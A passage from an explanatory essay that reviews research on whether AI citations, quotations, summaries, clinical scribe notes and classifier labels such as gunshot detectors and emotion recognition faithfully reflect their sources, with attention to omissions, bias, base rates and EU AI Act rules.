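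In their main test, Khan and Bhuyan added words to retrieved passages that the model had not cited for the sentence in question. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage for 9–15% of cited sentences, compared with 3% for questions based on other web pages.

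They also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search by rewarding correct answers. None cited noticeably better than the original, and one did slightly worse. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, but could have missed a smaller improvement.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another interpretation. Adding those words to a passage about the Joker brings it close to supporting the answer, so a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite it. The result also doesn't show that the Ledger article played no part, since the answer could have come from it both times. The experiment does show that matching words can be enough to move a citation. A more direct test of cause would apply the planted-typo test to facts, following a condition that Wallat and colleagues propose but did not test. If somebody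 changes "Berlin" to "Bonn" in the cited passage, a model that relies on the passage should write "Bonn" or stop citing it.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for what makes it add a citation. They asked for the capital of Uganda, for example, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant document. Then they transferred pieces of the model's internal activity from one run to the other. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the country in the question also appeared in the document. The model's activity at the point where it wrote the answer mattered less than they expected. When they strengthened the components involved in citing, the model added over 90% of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers hardly changed.

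They conclude that the model may cite by a shallow rule that runs alongside the process of answering. That is plausible, but they did not trace how the model produced its answers. Their irrelevant documents also seem to have been about other subjects, so a matching name was a reliable sign of a relevant document in this experiment. A document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital would be a harder test.

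Readers may not need to care what caused a model to make a claim. A lawyer who opens the cited case and finds that it supports the claim has checked the claim, however the model produced it. The cause matters more to someone who doesn't open the case and takes the citation as evidence that the system looked the answer up.

### Legal research tools

Lawyers were among the first professionals to be sold RAG as a cure for invented sources. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial products with more than 200 questions and found that 17% to 33% of the answers contained false information or cited a source that didn't support the claim. Many of those sources were real. Lexis+ AI, for example, attributed a real case to a Judge Wilgarten, who never existed. The companies disputed the findings and have since replaced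 or updated the products, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

More recent results vary with the type of question. Afane and colleagues used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance laws and took the correct answers from a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% |
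| Lexis+ AI | 64% |
| STARA | 83% |
| STARA, after corrections to the answer key | 92% |

Westlaw AI mostly erred by reporting laws that didn't exist or didn't apply, while Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the laws it should have found. Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to shorten the background they gave it.

The corrections revealed gaps in the survey itself. In 135 of the 181 cases where STARA seemed to have found a law that wasn't there, the law did exist and the government's lawyers had missed it. Afane and colleagues made these corrections only for STARA, so the 92% isn't comparable with the other tools' scores. A smaller check on three questions suggests that corrections would have raised Lexis+ AI's score somewhat and Westlaw AI's very little.

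A quotation can contain an exception to the claim it is meant to support, as in one of STARA's remaining errors. STARA reported that Michigan "uses a weekly wage method" to calculate benefits, but the statutory sentence it quoted limits that method to benefit years beginning before October 2000. The sentence is still in Michigan's code, and the question was unclear about whether expired rules counted, which partly explains the error.

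Vals AI's *VLAIR* reports much more favourable results. In July 2025, four other products answered 200 research questions and scored 74–78% on a mix of accuracy, sources and presentation, compared with 69% for lawyers working without generative AI. All of them struggled with the one question that covered all 50 states, the kind of task that Afane and colleagues tested. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the study left out the biggest products. At least one of the participants is also a Vals AI customer.

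Das and colleagues tested eight systems that researchers had built from standard parts. Between 8% and 48% of the answers contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, depending on the system and the body of law. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a more informal trial, in which experienced defenders asked Google's NotebookLM 100 questions. They found problems in 66% of the answers, even though the system had relevant briefs to work from.

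Citing real sources can also make false quotations more believable. In April 2026, a US appeals court criticised a lawyer over briefs prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. LLRX reports that the briefs cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments.

### Quotations checked by software

Software can easily catch false quotations. The simplest method is string matching, which searches the source for the exact characters between the quotation marks. A system can also prevent misquotation by having the model give only a location, such as "passage 3, sentence 2", and having ordinary software copy the text from there. The model can still give the wrong location, but the quotation will be exact.

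Researchers have used string matching to check quotations in experiments on debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes a version in which two models read a text and argue for opposite answers to a question about it, while a judge sees only the debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) gives the instructions for a language-model judge. Software marks a quotation as verified if it exactly matches the source text, and the judge is instructed not to trust any other quotations.

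Human judges seem to rely on these marks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), 16 of the 21 human judges gave feedback after one experiment, and 81% of those said they mostly relied on quotes to decide. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used a different debate setup, which relied on the debaters being more capable than the judges and gave them no privileged access to the correct answers.

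A verified quotation guarantees that the words are in the source. Under the terms used here, "the article contains these words" is a record, even if a model with a strong prior chose the quotation, because the check doesn't involve the model. But the check doesn't show whether the selection was fair. If an article contains the sentence "The drug is safe in adults but not in children", then "The drug is safe" will pass. Requiring whole sentences would prevent this kind of cut, but a selection of whole sentences can also mislead, as the railway chatbot's did.

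In law, even a complete and exact quotation may be worthless if a later court has overruled the case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim needs an authority that supports it for the relevant place, date and kind of proceeding, and that a real citation doesn't establish this.

Debate is a partial remedy, because quoting what the other side left out helps the opponent's case. If a second model had argued against the railway's refund, it could have quoted "Section 3 does not apply to promotional fares", and the software would have verified that quotation too. This only works if the opponent has access to the whole rule book, since neither debater can quote the exception if both receive only the same two passages.

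## Summarising what was said or written

The railway chatbot quoted its rule book exactly but misled the customer by what it left out. A summary also has to leave things out. *For the record* distinguishes transcription, which requires being faithful to what somebody said, from deciding what a clinical note can safely omit, which requires judgement.

Suppose a social worker writes these notes about an elderly man: "Mr Jones washes, dresses and cooks for himself. He fell twice this month, both times at night. He doesn't want a carer." A summary can depart from them in several ways.

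| Departure | Summary | Do the notes support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Mr Jones has not fallen this month. | No |
| Unsupported addition | Mr Jones fell because of his sleeping pills. | No |
| Over-generalisation | Mr Jones falls at night. | Debatable |
| Omission | Mr Jones washes, dresses and cooks for himself and doesn't want a carer. | Yes |
| Changed emphasis | Although he fell twice this month, both times at night, Mr Jones washes, dresses and cooks for himself and doesn't want a carer. | Yes |

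Additions are often based on something a person said. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a draft note from a heart clinic that contained the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about their history of cancer. Rebecca Andrews, a doctor interviewed in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, had a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein. The AI scribe's note described the patient as a vegetarian.

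Over-generalisation is harder to classify. "Mr Jones falls at night" describes two falls in a month as a habit, and people will disagree about whether two are enough.

### Two supported summaries, two decisions

A care manager has to decide from a summary of a social worker's notes whether somebody should check on Mr Jones at night. The notes fully support two different summaries. She will probably close the case if she reads "Mr Jones washes, dresses and cooks for himself and doesn't want a carer", but will probably arrange a visit if she reads "Mr Jones fell twice this month, both times at night".

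One test of a summary's faithfulness is to split it into separate claims and check each one against the source. This test can't detect the judgement a model used in choosing what to include, because any selection of sentences copied from the source will pass. Three sentences allow 2³ − 1 = 7 selections, and a consultation of 50 sentences allows more than a quadrillion.

A test of completeness would catch the missing falls only if somebody had already decided that falls matter. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, compared hospital notes with films of ward rounds. A panel of surgeons, junior doctors, scientists and laypeople first agreed on what counts as a major point, and a senior clinician then graded each thing that anyone said. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked doctors whether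 an AI-written note left out anything they would have included. Both methods are sensible, but they compare one judgement about what matters with another.

A public rule can remove some of the choice about what a summary includes. If a council requires every summary to report any falls in the past month, the rule settles whether to mention them, and anyone with the notes can check whether the summary complies. Such rules cover only what their writers anticipated.

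### Over-general summaries of research

Researchers who tested the drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes concluded that two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks and had no effect on body mass index. The language model LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised this as "dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omits the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and adds a claim about safety, which the original conclusion did not mention.

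The example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models and looked for three kinds of broad wording: claims about a whole category of people or things with no number or quantifier, such as "parental warmth is protective"; results reported in the present tense; and recommendations for action. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and of their summaries by four of the models, contained at least one of these.

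| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies mostly backfired, roughly doubling the odds of broad wording across the models tested this way. Making the models' word choice less random cut those odds by 76%.

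Peters and Chin-Yee also had three models summarise 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for doctors. The odds of broad wording were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The gap might have been smaller if the human summaries had come from university press offices, which Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge may have stronger incentives to exaggerate findings. This part of the study did not include Claude.

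These figures count changes of wording, some of which hardly matter. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats, and a model changed this to "does not significantly increase". Both this and the dulaglutide summary count as over-generalisations. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether the evidence justified the broader claims, so the 89 broad summaries aren't necessarily false.

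Developers have since replaced all of these models. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that the tendency persisted in at least one later generation. The language models in that study rated unquantified claims as more credible than either laypeople or scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred such claims for scientific reporting, whereas the human participants disliked them. The study measured judgements of sentences, though, which may not predict how a model summarises.

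### The same care notes with the gender changed

Planted typos show whether an output changes when it should. Another test is to change something that should make no difference. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used notes on 617 older people from a London local authority, swapped the person's gender in a copy of each, and had four models summarise both versions at six lengths. If "Mrs Smith" and "Mr Smith" have the same illnesses, summaries of their needs should mention the same things.

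Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences by gender. Google's Gemma used about 5% more words on physical health and 8% more on mental health for men than for women. It wrote "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men, and "complex" 167 times about men and 105 times about women. From the same notes, it described a man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" but wrote of a woman, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care", a difference that would probably lead a care manager to see the man first.

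In another pair, the man had been treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". The vaguer phrase is true, so checking it against the notes would find no error. Gemma's bias was in what it left out and how it worded the rest. Rickman also searched the summaries from all four models for 54 medical terms that were absent from the original notes. The models invented one 18 times in about 1.6 million opportunities.

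Unlike a test of faithfulness, the swap reveals a choice without anyone having to say which choice was right. It needs many pairs, because a single pair might differ by chance, and it detects only the bias that somebody thought to look for. Rickman studied short notes and models from 2024, and did not test whether the wording changed anyone's decisions. Llama 3's result suggests that a model can summarise such notes without this particular bias.

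### How good are AI clinical notes?

Taylor and colleagues had 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, try an AI scribe in the summer of 2024 and assess 356 of its draft notes. In 18% of the notes, the scribe had omitted something the doctor would have included. In 11.5% it had invented something, and in 9.3% it had misused something from the conversation, such as by listing a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. The doctors thought that 5.3% of the notes contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One note wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes. These rates may be too low, because the doctors checked the notes from memory, typically about four hours after the visit.

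The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that evaluators found wrong, invented or missing information in notes from most of the AI scribes the province had approved. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) adds that evaluators tested 20 vendors' systems with only two simulated conversations. Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the evaluation was several years old and that the systems had since improved.

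Human notes are not very complete either. Treloar and colleagues filmed 135 surgical ward rounds in which interns, the most junior doctors, usually took the notes. Of 1,230 major points, the notes recorded 67.6% correctly and 4.1% incorrectly, and omitted 28.3%. One patient said "I still feel nauseous", and the note read "Denies nausea or vomiting". The best intern recorded 88.9% of points correctly and the worst 35.5%, and experience made no measurable difference. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* examined 49 recorded visits to clinics for US veterans, and only 31 of the notes accurately reflected the concerns patients raised.

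The ward-round figures aren't comparable with the scribe's, though they look worse. Treloar and colleagues counted missing points, about 2.6 per note, while Taylor and colleagues counted notes with something missing. A film also reveals omissions that a busy doctor would not remember.

UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study led by Ashok Reddy in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five simulated visits. Raters who didn't know who had written each note scored the human notes higher for all five. According to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026), the gap was largest for a visit about back pain with background noise, where humans averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the scribes 20.3. For a visit about chest pain, the averages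 were 42.2 and 34.8. NEJM Clinician reports that two of the recordings had accented speech and that the speakers in another wore masks, so at least one visit had none of these difficulties, and the human notes scored higher there too.

Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Clinical Notes*, got a much closer result from 97 real visits. Specialists who had not been present wrote notes from the recordings, and other clinicians compared these with an AI scribe's notes. The specialists' notes averaged 4.25 out of 5 and the scribe's 4.20. Raters found invented content in 20% of the specialists' notes and 31% of the scribe's, but they judged the scribe's notes more thorough and preferred them more often (47% to 39%). The study excluded recordings with very poor sound. Four of its five authors have worked for Suki, which makes the scribe.

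In a third comparison, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, the AI notes scored higher than the human ones, 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6. They were more thorough but slightly less accurate. This study had only 18 pairs of notes, and the human ones came from ordinary clinical practice, where doctors are short of time. That may explain some of the difference from Reddy's results, in which thoroughness was one of the scribes' worst areas. It doesn't explain Palm's results, since those specialists were also writing for a study.

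Pointing out that humans also select and make mistakes is therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks AI notes must be worse, but it doesn't make either kind of note a record. It also doesn't account for a difference in scale. An intern who tends to leave out drug changes affects their own patients, while a tendency like Gemma's would affect everyone whose notes the local authority ran through the model. A doctor checking a draft also has to notice that something is missing, whereas they would know what they had decided to leave out of a note they wrote themselves.

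### Three kinds of claim in one psychiatric note

Roth and Ayers develop this last point for psychiatry, where they think an AI scribe does at least three different jobs in a single note. The jobs differ in how the claims in each part of the note relate to the tool's data, not in how the model works.

The history of the patient's illness is mostly narrative synthesis, which means reorganising what the patient said. Someone with the recording can check most of it, but the wording may matter more than the facts. A psychiatrist might deliberately write "cluster B traits", a term for a group of personality features, because a patient is not ready for the diagnosis "borderline personality disorder". If the AI scribe writes the diagnosis instead, the note looks normal. The psychiatrist can correct it, but has to remember a decision they never said aloud.

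Suicide risk is a more serious example. "Patient denies suicidal ideation" implies that the clinician asked about suicidal thoughts and the patient said no. "Patient does not endorse suicidal ideation" shows that the clinician had the risk in mind, without specifying whether they asked. A clinician may choose the second wording on purpose, for instance after assessing the risk another way. If nobody mentions suicide during the visit, a scribe working from the transcript will probably write nothing about it. The note would be faithful to the transcript, but if the patient later died by suicide, a court might see no evidence that the psychiatrist had considered the risk.

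AI scribes can include things in a summary that nobody said. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, studied AI transcription tools in social care through 39 interviews at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. Social Work Today reports that one social worker described a summary that indicated suicidal ideation when the client had never talked about it.

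The mental status examination is the part of the note that describes how the patient looked, moved, spoke and thought. Writing it requires observational inference. A surgeon may say "lungs clear bilaterally" during an examination, and a scribe can write that down, but psychiatrists don't usually say aloud that a patient seems agitated, partly because it could damage the relationship. The scribe has to infer such findings from indirect evidence. Most of these tools use only the transcript, which can show that someone's thoughts wander but not that their voice trembles. The audio would capture the trembling voice, but neither source records eye contact or the smell of alcohol.

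Better sensors would help with missing data. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that also had video by using it to take simulated medication histories. It got 46 of 2,160 items (about 2%) wrong. But drug names and doses are facts that another person can check. Roth and Ayers argue that if a camera led a scribe to write "poor eye contact", this would still be a machine's inference where readers expect a clinician's observation. The inference might even be harder to question, because it would usually be plausible.

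The third job is diagnostic reasoning, which goes in the assessment and plan at the end of the note. The scribe can transcribe the plan if the doctor explains it to the patient, but may fill in the rest if the doctor cuts the explanation short. Suppose a patient describes mood swings and the scribe suggests bipolar disorder. A psychiatrist who has known the patient for years might suspect drug use instead, but may be less likely to think of it after reading the scribe's suggestion.

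A mistake in one part of a note can spread to another. In Roth and Ayers' example of the patient with worsening depression, the scribe writes "normal psychomotor activity" and so proposes ordinary outpatient treatment. The observation and the plan fit together, which makes both more convincing to the psychiatrist, but their agreement isn't extra evidence because the scribe based the plan on the observation. Only a comparison with what the psychiatrist saw would expose the error, and the scribe doesn't have that information.

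Roth and Ayers concede that nobody has tested their claims about reviewing drafts in psychiatry, and they assume a perfect transcript. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026), a large study, is consistent with their worry. It compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups and found more psychiatric symptoms in those written with AI scribes. Yet the odds that the doctor made a referral, added a psychiatric diagnosis or prescribed an antidepressant were 17% lower than at visits in the same period without a scribe. Perhaps doctors pay less attention to symptoms they didn't write down themselves. Or perhaps the scribes record mild complaints that doctors would rightly have left out, although that wouldn't explain why treatment became less likely. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, and it relied on another language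 model to measure the symptoms.

### Would provenance labels work?

Roth and Ayers want developers to put provenance labels on every field of a note. They also want the tool to leave a field blank, or flag it for the clinician, if the available data can't support an answer.

Some of these labels are easy to assign. Ordinary software can check whether a phrase appears word for word in the transcript, and a fixed rule can flag any comment on eye contact if there was no camera. Most of a note falls between these cases. When a scribe turns a patient's answer about hearing voices into "denied auditory hallucinations", people will disagree about whether that is transcription in medical language or an inference.

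People can agree on whether a note contains invented content if they share a definition. In the study by Palm and colleagues, pairs of raters agreed closely, with an average score of 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But they judged whole notes, and deciding how each sentence arose is harder. Definitions also vary between studies. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports that published rates of invented content in medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. *Beyond human ears* attributes part of the variation among AI scribes to definitions, since some researchers count only factual errors and others include omissions.

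If the scribe's own model writes "transcribed" next to a sentence, somebody has to check that label too. Roth and Ayers make a similar point about asking a scribe to explain its draft, because the explanation is also generated text. A better label would link each transcribed sentence to a moment in the recording so that a reader could play it, but the clinic would have to keep the audio.

A more basic limitation is that labels can only be attached to words in the note, so they can't mark omissions, which were the most common problem in the notes that Taylor and colleagues collected. Software could show which parts of the transcript the note didn't use, but a note on an hour's conversation would leave out most of it, usually for good reason.

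It is unclear whether readers would use the labels. In the UC Davis trial, doctors left 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data unchanged, and individual doctors changed between 2% and 69% of the words on average. They may have read the notes they left unchanged, since they found nothing wrong with 68% of the notes they assessed. CP24 (2026) reports that the auditor in Ontario found that users didn't have to confirm they had checked their notes, and recommended adding this step to the software.

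The human judges in the debate experiments relied on quotations that software had marked as verified, which is mildly encouraging. But those judges had little else to go on, whereas a doctor remembers the visit and has another patient waiting. Labels could also do harm if doctors stopped checking everything marked "transcribed". Andrews points out that "do" and "don't" sound alike, and a passage that confused them would still be marked "transcribed". An experiment could test for this by planting errors in both transcribed and inferred passages and giving labelled notes to half the doctors and unlabelled notes to the rest. If the labels work, the doctors who have them should catch more errors in the inferred passages than the other doctors do, without missing more in the transcribed ones.

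## Labels and scores

A doctor who doubts one sentence of a clinical note can compare it with the rest of the note. If the software files the consultation under "low mood", the doctor has only those two words to judge by. The label doesn't show the judgements people made when they chose the software's categories, labelled the examples it learned from, and decided which kind of mistake would be worse.

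### From a sound to a word

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Suppose a city hangs microphones on lamp posts to detect gunfire. For each loud sound, the classifier calculates a raw score for every category on a list that the developer fixed before training. A common formula turns the raw scores z into shares that add up to 1:

share of category i = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

A classifier gives one bang a raw score of 3 for "firework", 2 for "gunshot" and 0 for "backfiring car". (All the gunshot numbers here are invented.) These scores give "firework" a share of 71% and "gunshot" 26%, so the classifier returns "firework". If the developer had left "firework" off the list of labels, the same raw scores would give "gunshot" 88%. A model trained on the shorter list would produce somewhat different scores, but it would still have to give the firework one of the labels on that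 list.

The raw scores depend on the training examples. According to *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act*, by the US privacy group EPIC, emotion recognition software extracts features such as eyebrow position and compares them with examples already labelled with an emotion. The software therefore learns which emotion the labellers would have assigned to a face, and labellers may differ. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a study in northern Tanzania, found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in the same faces. Its results fit the view that people interpret faces using what their culture has taught them.

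The threshold is the score at which the system raises an alarm. If p is the probability of a gunshot, an alarm is worthwhile when

p × cost of a missed gunshot > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If a false alarm is as bad as a missed gunshot, the threshold is 50%, and the bang with a 26% share triggers no alert. If a missed gunshot is 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 5%, and the police receive a "gunshot" alert for a sound that the classifier rated much more likely to be a firework. That may be a sensible policy, but an officer who sees only the word "gunshot" can't tell whether it means "almost certainly a gunshot" or "worth a look". The calculation also assumes that the shares are accurate probabilities, which they often aren't.

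### One gunshot in a thousand sounds

Suppose one loud sound in 1,000 is a gunshot, and the detector catches 99% of gunshots and misfires on 1% of other sounds. Out of 100,000 loud sounds, it sorts them like this:

| | Gunshots | Other sounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "gunshot" | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Not labelled "gunshot" | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 "gunshot" labels are right, or about 9%. Yet each one reads as a report that somebody fired a gun.

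The detector is right about 99% of all sounds, which sounds impressive until one notices that a broken detector that never labelled anything a gunshot would be right about 99.9%. Researchers often use a measure called F1 to avoid this problem. It combines precision (the share of labels that are right, here 9%) with recall (the share of gunshots the detector catches, here 99%):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

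This gives the detector 0.17 out of 1.

The mistake here is almost the opposite of rewriting. A model that turns "prbolem" into "problem" gives too much weight to what usually appears on a page. The gunshot labels depend heavily on the sound, since a gunshot is 99 times as likely as another sound to trigger one. They are mostly wrong because neither the detector nor an officer who takes the word at face value has allowed for how rare gunshots are. In odds, the calculation is

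1/999 × 99/1 ≈ 1/10

In a district where one loud sound in ten is a gunshot, about 92% of the labels would be right. The software could give identical recordings from the two districts the same label, but the label would deserve much more trust in this district than in the quieter one. A second microphone would raise the figure in the quieter district from 9% to 91% if its errors were independent of the first one's. But both microphones would pick up the same firework, so their errors would not be independent.

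### Equal accuracy, different measurements

A good score on a fair test may not settle what a classifier measures. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, examines models whose outputs people treat as measurements. A "learned measurement function" takes observations made in some context and returns a number that people interpret as the value of a quantity, such as temperature. Engineers design an ordinary thermometer around a known physical effect, whereas the training data and the choice of model determine how a learned function turns observations into numbers.

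Suppose two such thermometers measure temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees on three days. The first reads 9, 20 and 31, and the second reads 11, 20 and 29. They have the same average error, so they would score equally on a standard test. But the difference between the hottest and coldest days is 22 degrees on the first thermometer and only 18 on the second.

Žliobaitė's proposed test is "measurement stability". Take any two functions, m₁ and m₂, that the same learning process could equally well have produced. The measurement is stable if, for every observation o and every context c in which the quantity keeps its meaning,

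m₁(φ₁(o), c) ≈ m₂(φ₂(o), c)

φ₁ and φ₂ pick out the features that each model uses, and ≈ allows for harmless changes of scale, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit. Testing one model for accuracy, or for robustness to noisy inputs, can't establish stability, because stability is a relation between models.

The evidence comes from one small case, in which Žliobaitė trained two simple linear models to infer air temperature from a public set of sensor readings. Both models used humidity. The first also used sensors for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and the second used sensors for hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. Žliobaitė trained them on the first 60% of the readings, skipped the next 20% and used them to predict temperature for the rest. The models had comparable errors and were about equally robust to added noise, but the gap between their predictions changed systematically with the true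 temperature.

This shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is, especially as Žliobaitė chose the sensors so that the models would rely on different evidence. Žliobaitė also holds that such a disagreement shows that the measurement isn't well defined, not that one model is worse. That seems too strong for temperature, because the dataset includes the true temperature and anyone can check which model came closer on a hot day. The argument is much more convincing for the software that rated a voice 63 out of 100 for warmth. If a retrained version gave the same voice 48, there would be no independent measurement to show which score was closer.

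Psychologists have long worried about a similar problem in their own tests. They say a test has "construct validity" if it measures what it claims to measure, such as intelligence or anxiety. Agreement between different ways of measuring the same thing is part of the evidence for construct validity, and Žliobaitė borrows this idea from psychology. But agreement isn't enough. Ten warmth classifiers might agree closely because they all learned from the same labellers, who liked low voices.

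### A smile and a happy person

For faces, the law comes closest to separating recording from inference in its rules on emotion. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Its *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* exempts "the mere detection of readily apparent expressions", such as a smile, unless someone uses them to identify or infer an emotion. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which are non-binding according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, give examples. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, but software that concludes a person is happy, or takes the lack of a smile to mean an employee is unhappy, is doing emotion recognition.

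Many psychologists would draw the line in the same place. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, call the step from a smile to happiness a "reverse inference", because it goes from an effect back to a possible cause. It requires an estimate of

p(happiness | smile)

They set four conditions for it. Happy people must smile often enough (reliability), people who aren't happy must smile rarely enough (specificity), both patterns must hold across cultures and situations (generalisability), and there must be independent evidence that the people were happy (validity). If any condition fails, they recommend writing "smile" and not mentioning happiness.

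The first two conditions correspond to the gunshot detector's 99% and 1%, and facial expressions meet them much less well. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* quotes Barrett as saying that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they aren't. If office workers were angry 5% of the time and scowled 5% of the time when they weren't, perhaps because they were concentrating, 2,000 observations would include 25 angry scowls and 95 other scowls. Software that labelled every scowl "angry" would be right about 21% of the scowls.

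Recital 44 of the EU AI Act cites limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as grounds for concern about emotion recognition. Barrett and colleagues found the same three shortcomings in the research, and they say that studies almost never test a fourth condition, validity.

Other researchers think the link between faces and feelings is stronger than this suggests. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.30 between how strongly people reported feeling an emotion and how strongly they showed the predicted expression. They concluded that the two do not reliably occur together. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), points out that the association is larger than 76% of the combined effects reported in personality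 and social psychology. Both sides may be right, because a correlation of 0.30 is respectable support for a theory but accounts for only 9% of the variation in intensity, which is little help to a manager who wants to know whether one employee is unhappy.

The best evidence that faces are informative is also stronger for groups than for individuals. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 recordings of people reacting to short videos. Averaging the facial expressions of everyone who watched a video predicted their average feelings well, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Predictions from individual reactions were only modestly accurate, even though the researchers had told participants to use their faces expressively. An employer therefore has much less reason to trust a label on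 one worker's face than a film studio has to trust an average across an audience.

Results also differ between emotions. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor*, about a computer tutor, reports that face-reading software matched students' own reports 75.6% of the time overall. The figure was 84% for happiness and 7% for surprise.

Defenders of the traditional view, on which each basic emotion has a typical expression, explain many mismatches by saying that people hide what they feel. That could be true, and it may be enough to defend the theory, but a system will still wrongly label someone "happy" when they smile to cover their anger.

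### How apparent is a readily apparent expression?

Labeling a smile looks much safer than labeling an emotion. Researchers describe faces with the Facial Action Coding System, a manual that breaks an expression down into movements such as "lip corner puller". *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response* notes that the system contains no emotion terms. Its coding rules don't refer to any model, so a trained person with the video can check whether a label follows them.

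But software detects some movements better than others. For *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) filmed 163 Dutch speakers describing times when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. A program coded 25 facial movements, and the researchers compared its results with a trained human coder's on a sample of the clips. Only ten movements reached their minimum F1 score of 0.65. The ten included the movement that makes a smile, but not the lowered brows or turned-down mouth corners that make a frown. The Commission gives both frowns and smiles as examples of basic facial expressions. Manokara and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one human coder, so some of the mistakes may have been the coder's.

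Their main result supports treating smiles and feelings separately. Smiling was a distinguishing feature of only eight of the 22 emotions, and those eight included both tenderness and schadenfreude.

The Act's distinction only partly matches the evidential one. The Commission says that inferring a pilot's fatigue isn't emotion recognition, because fatigue is a physical state. But inferring fatigue from drooping eyelids goes beyond what was observed, just as inferring sadness would. There are good reasons for the law to treat the two differently, since warning a tired pilot can save lives, but those reasons concern the subject and purpose of the inference. Purpose also matters for the newsreaders. If the broadcaster starts using its smile counts to infer which of them are unhappy, the exemption no longer applies, even though the counts are the same.

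The Commission also separates "identifying" an emotion, by matching a face to a preprogrammed emotion, from "inferring" it with methods such as machine learning. It reads the ban as covering both. That seems right, because a hand-written rule that smiling people are happy is no better supported than a learned one.

### Number plates, gender and intent

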